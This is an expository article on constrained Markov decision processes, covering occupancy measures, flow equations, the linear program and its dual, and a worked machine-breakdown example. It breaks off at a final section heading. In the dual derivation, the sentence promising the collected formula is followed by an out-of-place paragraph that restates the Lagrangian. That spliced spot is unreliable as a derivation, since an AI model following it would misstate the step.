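# Constrained Markov decision processes and their mathematical structure

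## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions in an environment that responds partly at random. Each step brings a reward and may also bring one or more kinds of cost. The agent's goal is to maximize expected reward over time while keeping each expected cumulative cost within a fixed limit. The model extends the ordinary Markov decision process, which dates from the 1950s and has a reward but no cost limits.

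Many practical problems have this form. A transmitter delivers messages fastest at full power, so Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) minimize delay subject to limits on average and peak power. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes networks that guarantee a user bounds on delay, loss and throughput if the user's traffic respects agreed limits. A highway department may want to minimize spending while keeping the expected share of roads in bad condition below some level. In robotics, the reward usually represents success at a task and the cost represents damage. For example, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained control policies for a humanoid robot and for a small drone that had to fly between waypoints without collisions.

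### The ordinary Markov decision process

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Shwartz start with a set of states and, for each state s, a set of available actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and moves the process to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. An initial distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing it determines the probability of every possible run of states and actions.

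Because a run may go on for ever, the theory usually weights rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the value by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of reward per step:

R(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

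In these normalized units, an agent that earns 1 at every step has value 1, whatever the discount factor γ. One can also read γ as the probability that the process survives each step, so γ = 0.9 gives an expected lifetime of ten steps.

Without budgets, the best policy takes a very simple form. Let v\*(s) be the highest value, before normalization, that any policy can reach from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

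v\*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove this by showing that the right-hand side, applied to any two guesses at v\*, shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor γ. Repeated application therefore converges to a single solution. Picking an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a policy that never randomizes, needs no memory, and reaches v\*(s) from every starting state at once. As *MDP Basics* stresses, this is much more than optimality for one particular initial distribution. The construction works because the agent can settle each state separately: once the values of the next states are known, nothing else about the rest of the process matters to the choice. A budget ties the states together, since cost that the agent incurs in one of them leaves less to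 spend in the others.

### Adding costs and budgets

A CMDP adds cost functions c₁, …, cₙ, which assign a cost to each state and action just as r assigns a reward, and a budget bᵢ for each. The normalized expected cost Cᵢ(π) has the same formula as R(π), with cᵢ in place of r. The problem is then:

maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

A policy that meets every budget is feasible, and an optimal policy has the highest reward of any feasible policy. If the budgets are too tight, no policy is feasible. With n = 0, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. In this basic version, the reward and costs share one discount factor. The initial distribution is part of the problem because the optimal policy can depend on it.

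Sign conventions differ between authors. Feinberg and Shwartz, for instance, write every criterion as a reward and require the constrained ones to stay above a lower bound. Negating both a constrained reward and its lower bound gives a cost with an upper bound, or budget.

### A machine that can break down

A small example shows the effect of the budget. A machine has two states, Running and Stopped, and starts in Running. In Running, the operator can choose "Slow", which earns 1 and keeps the machine in Running, or "Fast", which earns 2 but moves the machine to Stopped with probability 0.5. A step in Stopped earns nothing, costs 1, and returns the machine to Running. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.18 in normalized cost, or 1.8 in total discounted cost.

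There is no choice of action in the stopped state, so only two policies always take the same action in the same state. The policy that always runs slow earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and a normalized reward of 1.00, and its cost is 0.

For always running fast, let V be the total discounted reward from Running. A stopped machine earns nothing for one step and is then back where it began, so the total from Stopped is 0.9V. Hence

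V = 2 + 0.9 · (0.5 · V + 0.5 · 0.9V) = 2 + 0.855V,

which gives V = 2/0.145 ≈ 13.79, or 1.379 in normalized units. Let K be the total discounted cost from Running. From Stopped it is 1 + 0.9K, so

K = 0.9 · (0.5 · K + 0.5 · (1 + 0.9K)) = 0.45 + 0.855K,

and K = 0.45/0.145 ≈ 3.10, or 0.310 normalized.

Without the breakdown budget, always running fast would be optimal, because running slow for one step and fast ever after is worth 1 + 0.9 · 13.79 ≈ 13.41, less than the 13.79 from always running fast. But always running fast is infeasible, since its 0.310 exceeds the budget of 0.18. Always running slow is feasible but uses none of the budget.

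### Kinds of policy

The CMDP allows every policy, including many besides these two. A history-dependent policy may base its choice on everything that has happened so far, as in "run fast until the second breakdown, then slow for good", and may randomize. A stationary policy chooses from the current state alone, possibly at random. For example, the operator might toss a fair coin at every step in Running to decide between slow and fast. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it always takes the same action in a given state. Every stationary policy is also a history-dependent policy, one whose choice does not depend on the past. Markov policies, which may depend on the time step as well as the current state, lie between the stationary and the history-dependent policies. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no agreement on whether "stationary"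 already excludes randomization.

A mixture policy draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines these as "mixing policies" and includes the initial draw when averaging to get the expected cost. For example, an operator might toss a fair coin on the first day and, depending on the result, run the machine fast or slow forever. This policy is not stationary, because on later days the operator has to remember how the coin fell. A history-dependent policy can reproduce it exactly by tossing the coin at the first step and repeating the first action from then on.

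| Policy for the machine | Kind | Reward | Cost (budget 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | Deterministic | 1.000 | 0 |
| Always fast | Deterministic | 1.379 | 0.310 |
| Fair coin at every step in Running | Stationary | 1.224 | 0.184 |
| Fair coin once, at the start | Mixture | 1.190 | 0.155 |
| Fast until the second breakdown, then slow | History-dependent | 1.174 | 0.142 |

Tossing a fair coin exceeds the budget in one row and meets it in the next, depending on whether the coin is tossed at each step or once per machine. A machine that always runs fast spends nearly a third of its discounted time in Stopped, where it cannot run fast, so tossing once per machine gives fast running a smaller share of the total time than tossing at each step.

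The difference between the classes matters less than it seems for expected discounted totals. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) notes that when the model is known and does not change over time, restricting the search to stationary policies does not worsen the best achievable result. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, for any policy, some mixture of finitely many deterministic policies has the same expected reward and costs. The proof covers models in which the process ends soon enough under every policy, including finite discounted problems if 1 − γ is treated as the probability of ending at each step. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* gives conditions under which a randomized stationary policy can be split into a weighted combination of deterministic ones. Policies with equal expected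 totals can still produce quite different individual runs.

### What the budget does and does not limit

The constraint in a CMDP applies to a sum of costs over time, averaged over runs. It does not limit the cost of any single step or run. For example, every step in Stopped costs 1, far above the budget of 0.18. Under the one-time coin toss, half of all machines run fast for ever at an expected cost of 0.310, but the slow half brings the overall expected cost down to 0.155, which is within the budget.

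Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to this kind of averaging. They argue that a robot that has just entered a crowded passage should keep its future collision risk low, whatever its expected risk was when it set out. Their stricter model limits the expected remaining cost after every history that can occur. If the limit on total cost were 1.8 in both of the machine's states, the one-time coin toss would violate it as soon as the operator had run fast once, because the expected remaining cost would then be at least 3.10.

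The stricter requirement also changes which policies suffice. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. One action there has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has no reward or cost. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A stationary policy must treat the third state the same way in both cases, so it can never take the rewarded action, and its expected reward is 0. A history-dependent policy can take that action only when the limit is 1, which gives an expected reward of γ/2. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard under such constraints, but that a polynomial-time method finds near-optimal history-dependent policies if small violations are allowed.

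*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, among which the CMDP's expected cumulative budget is one of the most popular. One alternative limits the expected cost at each time step. For the machine, that would cap the probability of being in Stopped at any given step. Another requires the cost of each step to stay below a threshold with probability one. Any threshold under 1 would forbid Stopped and leave only slow running.

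A third alternative limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A budget of 0.05 expected unsafe visits guarantees a probability of at most 0.05, because the chance of at least one visit can never exceed the expected number of visits. But a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the budget. A robot that collides in 1% of its runs, ten times in each, has a collision probability of 0.01 but an expected 0.1 collisions per run. Mestres and colleagues extend an existing training method to probability constraints because a suitable cost budget can imply the limit on probability but is not equivalent to it.

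One can also require every run to stay within the cumulative budget. In the machine example, "fast until the second breakdown, then slow" meets this requirement. Its breakdowns come at steps 1 and 3 at the earliest, so the total discounted cost is at most 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, below 1.8. No stationary policy that ever runs fast can meet it, because even if the policy rarely runs fast, there is some chance of breakdowns at steps 1, 3 and 5, which already add up to 2.219. Whether another risk is acceptable depends on how much the run has cost so far, and the states "Running" and "Stopped" do not record that. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general point with a two-stage problem in which a risky action fits the remaining budget after one history and exceeds it after another.

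The usual remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. In Wachi and colleagues' version, it starts at the full total budget, and after each step the cost is subtracted and the result divided by γ, since later costs count for less. They use the same method to rewrite the ordinary expected budget as a series of limits on single steps. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the costs the policy has incurred up to then, rather than a fixed ceiling that a safety engineer might set.

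Wachi and colleagues note that formulations that require the constraint to hold with probability one give more safety and usually less reward. A budget on expected cost is mathematically convenient, which helps explain its popularity. Cost accumulates by the same formula as reward, so for any number λ, the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost is the value of an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward at each step is r − λc.

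This suggests replacing the budget with a penalty λ on each unit of cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* connects this idea with a hypothesis of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which on a narrow reading holds that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. But an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and neither of the machine's two deterministic policies has a cost of 0.18. We still need to know whether any penalty can lead the operator to the best feasible policy, whether that policy has to randomize, and how to compute it when there are infinitely many policies to compare and the states can no longer be treated separately.

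## Occupancy measures: describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action

A policy can be long and complicated, but its expected reward and costs depend only on how much of its time the process spends on each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π collects these shares. For a state s and an action a,

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where Pr is the probability under π when the process starts from the initial distribution μ. Step t has weight γᵗ, as it does in the reward, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Some authors omit this factor, among them Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, and their entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead. "Occupation measure" and "state-action frequencies" are other names for the same idea.

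The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's probability times its reward. Collecting the terms that belong to each pair gives

R(π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sums without a subscript run over all pairs. The same steps with cᵢ in place of r give Cᵢ(π) = Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a). Reward and costs are therefore linear in x. If x is 30% of one occupancy measure plus 70% of another, its reward is 30% of the first reward plus 70% of the second, and likewise for every cost. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected totals, whatever the rewards and costs are.

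The machine has three state-action pairs. The five policies from the earlier comparison have these occupancy measures:

| Policy for the machine | Running, slow | Running, fast | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| Fair coin at every step in Running | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.184 |
| Fair coin once, at the start | 0.500 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| Fast until the second breakdown, then slow | 0.542 | 0.316 | 0.142 |

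The reward in each row is the first entry plus twice the second, and the cost is the third. In every row, the share of time in Stopped is 0.45 times the share spent running fast. The operator cannot change that ratio, because it follows from how the machine breaks down.

### The flow equations

Write x(s′) for the total share of time in state s′, the sum of x(s′, a) over its actions. By definition,

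x(s′) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′).

The term for t = 0 is (1 − γ) μ(s′), because μ gives the probability of starting in s′. Separating it from the later steps gives

x(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′).

To be in s′ at step t + 1, the process must have been in some state s at step t, taken some action a there, and moved to s′. The probability of that move is P(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier, so

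Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Substituting this and taking one factor γ outside leaves exactly the definition of x(s, a) inside the sum:

x(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Each state has one such flow equation. The equations can be read as describing a process that, after every step, continues with probability γ and otherwise restarts from μ. The left side is how often the process leaves s′, and the right side is how often it enters s′, by a restart or by a transition. Summing the equations over all states gives T = (1 − γ) + γT, where T is the total of the shares, so T = 1 without a separate condition.

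For the machine, the equations are

x(Running) = 0.1 + 0.9 · (x(Running, slow) + 0.5 · x(Running, fast) + x(Stopped)),

x(Stopped) = 0.9 · 0.5 · x(Running, fast).

The second is the ratio of 0.45 from the table. The derivation does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so the equations also hold for history-dependent policies.

### Any policy has a stationary equivalent

Take any policy π, however much it remembers, and let x be its occupancy measure. Define a stationary policy π′ that chooses each action as often as π does on average in that state:

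π′(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s) whenever x(s) > 0.

In states with x(s) = 0, let π′ choose in any way at all. This policy has the same occupancy measure as π.

To prove it, note first that x(s, a) = x(s) π′(a | s) for every pair, since both sides are zero in the states that π never visits. Substituting this product into the flow equations gives

x(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ x(s) P′(s′ | s),

where P′(s′ | s) is the probability that π′ moves the process from s to s′. The state shares of π′ satisfy the same equations, because π′ is a policy too. It remains to show that the equations have only one solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. The starting terms cancel, which leaves d(s′) = γ Σₛ d(s) P′(s′ | s). Each row of P′ adds up to one, so the sum of the absolute values of d is at most γ times itself, and it must be zero. Hence π and π′ spend the same share of time in every state.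 Within each state they also divide that time between the actions in the same way, so their occupancy measures are equal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion by inverting the matrix I − γP′.

For "fast until the second breakdown, then slow", the formula gives a probability of 0.316 / (0.542 + 0.316) ≈ 0.368 for running fast. An operator who independently chooses to run fast with this probability at every step in Running gets the same expected reward, 1.174, and the same expected cost, 0.142. Unlike under the original policy, some runs can exceed the budget. An occupancy measure records how much time the process spends on each state-action pair, but not the order of events or how much runs vary.

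The free choice in unvisited states does not affect the proof, since π′ never reaches those states either, but it means that several stationary policies can share one occupancy measure. Suppose the operator could choose between two kinds of repair in Stopped. An operator who always runs slow never needs to choose, so the occupancy measure does not specify which repair to use. That becomes a practical problem if the machine breaks down for a reason that the model omits. If μ gives every state a positive probability, then x(s) ≥ (1 − γ) μ(s) > 0 for every state s, so each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy.

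A similar construction works for a process with a fixed number of steps, but it counts visits at each step separately and produces a Markov policy. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this version for problems in which the losses change between episodes. The transitions stay the same, so the set of possible occupancy measures does too, and only the linear function on it changes.

### Every solution of the flow equations is an occupancy measure

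The same proof shows that every list of nonnegative numbers satisfying the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. Given such a list x, the ratios x(s, a) / x(s) define a stationary policy as before. The state shares of this policy solve the same equations as x(s), and those equations have only one solution, so x is the policy's occupancy measure. The proof does not assume that x came from a policy, only that its entries satisfy the flow equations and are nonnegative, so that the ratios are probabilities.

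Searching over all policies is therefore the same as searching over the nonnegative solutions of a finite list of linear equations. For the machine, the equations reduce to

x(Running, slow) + 1.45 · x(Running, fast) = 1, with x(Stopped) = 0.45 · x(Running, fast).

The solutions form a line segment, with the always-slow policy at one end and the always-fast policy at the other. On this segment, the reward is 1 + 0.55 · x(Running, fast) and the cost is 0.45 · x(Running, fast). A cost budget of 0.18 allows running fast at most 40% of the time, so no policy of any kind can achieve a reward above 1.22 within the budget.

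### A polytope with deterministic policies at its corners

In general, the solutions form a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its points. A coin toss also illustrates this without equations. If the toss decides at the start which of two policies to follow, the average of their occupancy measures describes the combined procedure. Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that a single rule can reproduce any such initial randomization over nonrandom stationary rules.

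A corner of the polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. The corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To see that each of these is a corner, suppose the occupancy measure x of a deterministic policy lay strictly between two other points y and z. No entry of y or z is negative, so both are zero wherever x is zero. Both are therefore positive only on actions the policy prescribes, so they equal x by the uniqueness argument.

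Conversely, if a stationary policy visits a state s and sometimes takes action a there and sometimes another action, its occupancy measure is not a corner. To see this, consider two variants that follow the original policy everywhere except in s. The first always takes a in s, and the second never does, keeping the other actions in their original proportions. Any weighted average of the variants' occupancy measures belongs to a policy that can differ from the original only in how often it takes a in s. Moving the weight from one variant to the other changes that probability continuously between 0 and 1, so some average is the occupancy measure of the original policy. This measure lies strictly between those of the two variants.

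A polytope can have far more corners than equations. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives a finite-horizon construction in which the totals of deterministic policies work like binary numbers. Each subset of the m states where a policy chooses action 1 gives a different total, so there are 2ᵐ totals. Listing the corners quickly becomes impractical as m grows, while there is only one flow equation per state.

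Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a matching result for long-run averages, assuming that every stationary policy leads to a single recurrent class of states. They also show that the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state. They apply this to a sensor that decides when to send updates over a channel that loses some packets. The best trade-offs between estimation error and transmission rate have corners at threshold policies, which transmit once enough time has passed since the last successful update. From one corner, one need only check the neighbouring thresholds, so the whole trade-off curve can be found without solving any Markov decision process.

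### Why averaging action probabilities goes wrong

Averaging the occupancy measures of always fast and always slow, with weights 0.58 and 0.42, uses the machine's budget exactly. The average has a cost of 0.58 · 0.3103 = 0.18 and assigns 0.42 to slow running, 0.40 to fast running and 0.18 to Stopped. A mixture policy with these weights has this occupancy measure.

It is tempting to run fast with probability 0.58 at every visit to Running instead. With probability p per visit, the flow equations give x(Stopped) = 0.45 · p · x(Running). The two shares add up to one, so the cost is

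C(p) = 0.45p / (1 + 0.45p).

At p = 0.58 this is about 0.207, or 15% over the budget. As with the two coin tosses, the difference comes from the time that always fast spends in Stopped. With a weight of 0.58, always fast contributes only 0.58 · 0.690 = 0.40 of fast running to the mixture, while always slow contributes 0.42 of slow running. The probability of choosing fast on each visit that matches the mixture is therefore 0.40/0.82 ≈ 0.488.

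Luo and Pappas give the general conversion for two policies that differ only in one state s. If w is the weight of the first policy's occupancy measure, the probability of following its action at each visit to s is

α = w · x₁(s) / (w · x₁(s) + (1 − w) · x₂(s)),

where x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in s. Their formula uses long-run shares, but the ratio argument above gives the same form for discounted ones. The weight and the probability agree only when both policies visit s equally often, apart from the trivial weights 0 and 1.

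The machine's cost is thus not a convex function of the action probability. If it were, the cost at an average of two probabilities would be no higher than the same average of their costs, but here the cost at the average is 0.207 and the average of the costs is 0.18. The feasible probabilities still form an interval, from 0 to 0.488, because there is only one choice to make and the cost increases with p.

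With two choices, the feasible set of action probabilities can be nonconvex. Suppose an operator skips an inspection with probability p, then overloads the uninspected machine with probability q. The operator incurs a cost of 1 only by doing both, so the expected cost is pq, up to a constant factor from discounting. The policies "always skip, never overload" (p = 1, q = 0) and "never skip, always overload" (p = 0, q = 1) both have an expected cost of 0. Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.25, which exceeds any smaller budget.

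Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives a cost of zero. The second policy always inspects, so it never reaches the state where it would overload an uninspected machine, and that instruction has no weight in the average. The ratio formula therefore returns a policy that skips half the inspections and never overloads. Action probabilities multiply along a path, so expected cost is nonlinear in them, but it is linear in the occupancy measure x because x already includes those products.

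### Borkar's convex analytic approach

The same geometry can replace the Bellman equation as the foundation of the whole theory. Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* describes this as turning a dynamic problem into a "static" one, the optimization of a function over a closed convex set of measures. The approach extends the linear programming method that Manne introduced for finite problems. Borkar gives three reasons for using it: it yields new proofs of known results, sometimes under weaker assumptions; it lets one compute near-optimal policies by linear or convex programming; and it handles extra constraints, for which dynamic programming is awkward or does not work.

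Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, applied this approach to processes with countably many states and three kinds of objective: discounted costs, costs over a fixed number of steps, and costs until the process leaves a given finite set of states. For each objective, Borkar chose an occupancy measure that makes the cost linear, then showed that stationary policies, or Markov policies when the number of steps is fixed, reach every occupancy measure that any policy can reach. Borkar also showed that the set of these measures is convex and compact, and that its extreme points, which generalize corners, come from deterministic policies.

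Because the set of occupancy measures is compact, a continuous function on it attains its best value. Without constraints, an optimal point is an average of extreme points, which correspond to deterministic policies. At least one of these points must be as good as the average, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Closed constraints on expected costs leave a smaller compact set, so some stationary policy is optimal if any policy is feasible. The smaller set can have new extreme points that belong to randomized policies, so the argument for a deterministic optimum no longer applies.

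The same reasoning covers objectives other than sums of rewards. Borkar's examples include minimizing the largest of several expected costs and matching a prescribed distribution of visits as closely as possible. The reasoning does not cover risk-sensitive cost, which is the expectation of an exponential of the total cost. The exponential turns the sum of the step costs into a product, so knowing how often the process visits each state-action pair is not enough to compute the expectation.

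### What changes with infinitely many states

A polytope in finitely many dimensions is compact, but with infinitely many states the best value may not be attained. Suppose that from a starting state with no reward an agent can pick any positive integer k, move to state k and stay there forever, earning 1 − 1/k per step. A larger k is better, so there is no optimal policy. As k grows, the share of time spent in any fixed state other than the start tends to zero. The limit keeps only the starting state's share of 1 − γ and loses the remaining share γ, which moves to ever higher-numbered states.

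Borkar rules this out by assuming that the set of actions in each state is compact and that transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The example fails the first condition because it allows every integer as an action. Under both conditions, for any given step and any probability below one, some finite set of states contains the process up to that step with at least that probability, whatever the policy. Discounting makes later steps negligible, so the set of occupancy measures is compact.

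Long-run averages need further conditions, because late steps count as much as early ones and the process can slowly drift away. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, prove that the set of occupancy measures is compact and that its extreme points correspond to deterministic policies, under regularity conditions on countable models. Arapostathis and Borkar (2019), in *Average cost optimal control under weak ergodicity hypotheses*, obtain an optimal occupancy measure under a "near-monotone" condition, which essentially makes the cost of distant states high enough that drifting toward them is not optimal. Arapostathis and Yüksel (2021), in *Optimality of Stationary and Deterministic Policies and Relaxed Existence Conditions*, keep that condition but require less continuity of the transitions.

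For continuous state spaces, *Occupation measures for controlled Markov processes* (Bhatt and Borkar, 1996) still characterizes occupancy measures as the solutions of a linear equation. When the model has no discounting and a run ends on reaching an absorbing set, some solutions may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. For example, a solution can include a circulation of any size around a closed loop of states that the process never enters from its start. The circulation enters each state in the loop as often as it leaves, so it satisfies the flow equations, but no policy produces it. Discounting prevents this because a circulation would lose a fraction 1 − γ at every step. For general absorbing models, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* adds the condition that a solution must put no weight where a certain reference measure puts none.

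That paper also describes the faces of the set, its flat parts of every dimension. In a finite model, the smallest face containing x consists of all occupancy measures that use only the state-action pairs x uses. If this face has dimension p, a mixture of at most p + 1 deterministic policies reproduces x. The paper also states the converse, that a mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies lies in a face of dimension at most p, but this is false for a square. The centre is the midpoint of two opposite corners, yet the smallest face containing it is the whole two-dimensional square. The occupancy measures of a one-step process with two equally likely starting states and two actions in each form such a square. The paper's formula for the smallest number of policies needed in a mixture is therefore only an upper bound.

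Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, study the extreme points of the set of occupancy measures with several expected totals fixed. They note that earlier results mostly concerned the set without such constraints. When no individual state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition, the extreme points of the constrained set are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies that meet the constraints. A deterministic policy can then achieve the same effect as randomizing by dividing a continuum of states finely between its actions.

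Liu and Li look for a matrix that maps every occupancy measure of one process to an occupancy measure of another, and they give a finite list of linear conditions that guarantee a matrix does this. They want the second process to be easier to solve, for instance because it splits into smaller independent processes. The second process generally has additional occupancy measures with no counterpart in the first. For the invertible maps they study, solving the original problem therefore means solving the new one with an extra constraint on its occupancy measures, even if the original had no budget.

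## The linear program and what its dual variables mean

The rewards, the costs and the flow equations are all linear in the occupancy measure. Finding the best policy within the budgets is therefore a linear program, the maximization of a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its unknowns are the shares x(s, a):

maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

x(s′) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) for every state s′,

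Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ bᵢ for every budget i,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the program has |S| · |A| unknowns, |S| flow equations and n budget constraints, and no share may be negative. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, arrange the coefficients in a matrix with one column for each state-action pair, one row for each state and one row for each budget. The budget values appear only on the right-hand side, so changing one does not change the matrix.

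With a single budget, checking whether any policy is feasible only requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process for the lowest cost any policy can reach and comparing that cost with the budget.

The machine's linear program has three unknowns, two flow equations and one budget constraint. Its solution is the occupancy measure that uses the whole budget, with 0.42 for slow running, 0.40 for fast running and 0.18 for Stopped. The operator earns 1.22 by running fast with probability 0.40/0.82 ≈ 0.488 at every step in Running.

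### Deriving the dual

For the machine, one can see directly that no policy earns more than 1.22. For larger problems, a second linear program, the dual, supplies the proof. Choose any number v(s) for each state and any number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each budget. If x is feasible, the two sides of each flow equation are equal, so adding v(s′) times their difference to the reward changes nothing. Adding λᵢ times the unused part of budget i cannot lower the reward. Hence

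Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) + Σ λᵢ (bᵢ − Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a)) + Σ v(s′) [(1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) − x(s′)].

Collecting the terms that contain each x(s, a) turns the right-hand side into

The linear program chooses a normalized discounted occupancy measure x(s, a) ≥ 0 to maximize the expected reward Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to a flow constraint at each state and the cost limits Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ bᵢ. With a multiplier v(s) for each flow constraint and λᵢ ≥ 0 for each cost limit, the Lagrangian is (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) + Σ λᵢ bᵢ + Σ x(s, a) [r(s, a) − Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)], where μ is the initial state distribution, γ is the discount factor and P gives the transition probabilities. The multiplier λᵢ is the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost i, and v plays the role of a value function for the penalized reward r − Σ λᵢ cᵢ.

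If none of the square brackets is positive, the last sum is at most zero, and the first two terms are an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The dual program looks for the lowest such bound:

minimize (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) + Σ λᵢ bᵢ

subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a,

λᵢ ≥ 0 for every budget i.

The dual constraints are the Bellman equation with "at least" in place of "equals the maximum", for an ordinary Markov decision process in which each unit of cost i reduces the reward by the multiplier λᵢ. For fixed multipliers, the smallest v that satisfies all the inequalities is the optimal value function of that process, in total rather than normalized units. The dual has |S| + n unknowns and |S| · |A| inequalities, because each primal constraint becomes an unknown and each primal unknown becomes an inequality.

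The linear program was first derived from the optimality equations, not from occupancy measures. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, trace the method to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s.

Try a price of 2 for the machine. Slow running requires v(Running) ≥ 1 + 0.9 · v(Running), so v(Running) is at least 10. Stopped requires v(Stopped) ≥ −2 + 0.9 · 10 = 7. With these values, running fast gives 2 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 7) = 9.65, which is below 10, so all the inequalities hold. The resulting bound is 0.1 · 10 + 0.18 · 2 = 1.36. This is correct but too generous. At a price of 11/9 ≈ 1.222, v(Running) is still 10 and v(Stopped) is 9 − 11/9 ≈ 7.78. Running fast now gives

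2 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 7.78) = 10,

the same as running slow. The bound is 0.1 · 10 + 0.18 · 11/9 = 1.22, exactly what the policy above earns. This proves that both are optimal.

By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, if either program has an optimal solution, so does the other, and their optimal values are equal. For finite programs, this holds even without Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet every budget with room to spare.

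### Complementary slackness

When the two optimal values agree, every inequality in the derivation must hold with equality. That gives two conditions:

λᵢ (bᵢ − Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a)) = 0 for every budget i,

x(s, a) · [v(s) − r(s, a) + Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] = 0 for every s and a.

By complementary slackness, a budget constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero, and an optimal policy visits only state-action pairs whose Bellman inequality holds with equality. Zadorojniy and Shwartz use the equivalent Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which combine feasibility in both programs with complementary slackness. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for x, v and λ to be optimal.

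In the machine example, all three shares are positive, so all three Bellman inequalities must be tight. Solving the resulting equations for v(Running), v(Stopped) and λ gives 10, 7.78 and 11/9. The operator can randomize between fast and slow without loss only because the two actions are equally good at this value of λ.

With a budget of 0.50, the operator runs fast all the time and leaves part of the budget unused. The budget constraint's dual variable is then zero, and v(Running) ≈ 13.79. Running slow for one step is worth 13.41, so its inequality has a slack of 0.38 and its share is zero. In states that an optimal policy never visits, the conditions do not require any inequality to be tight, so v may overstate the true value there.

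### The price as the value of more budget

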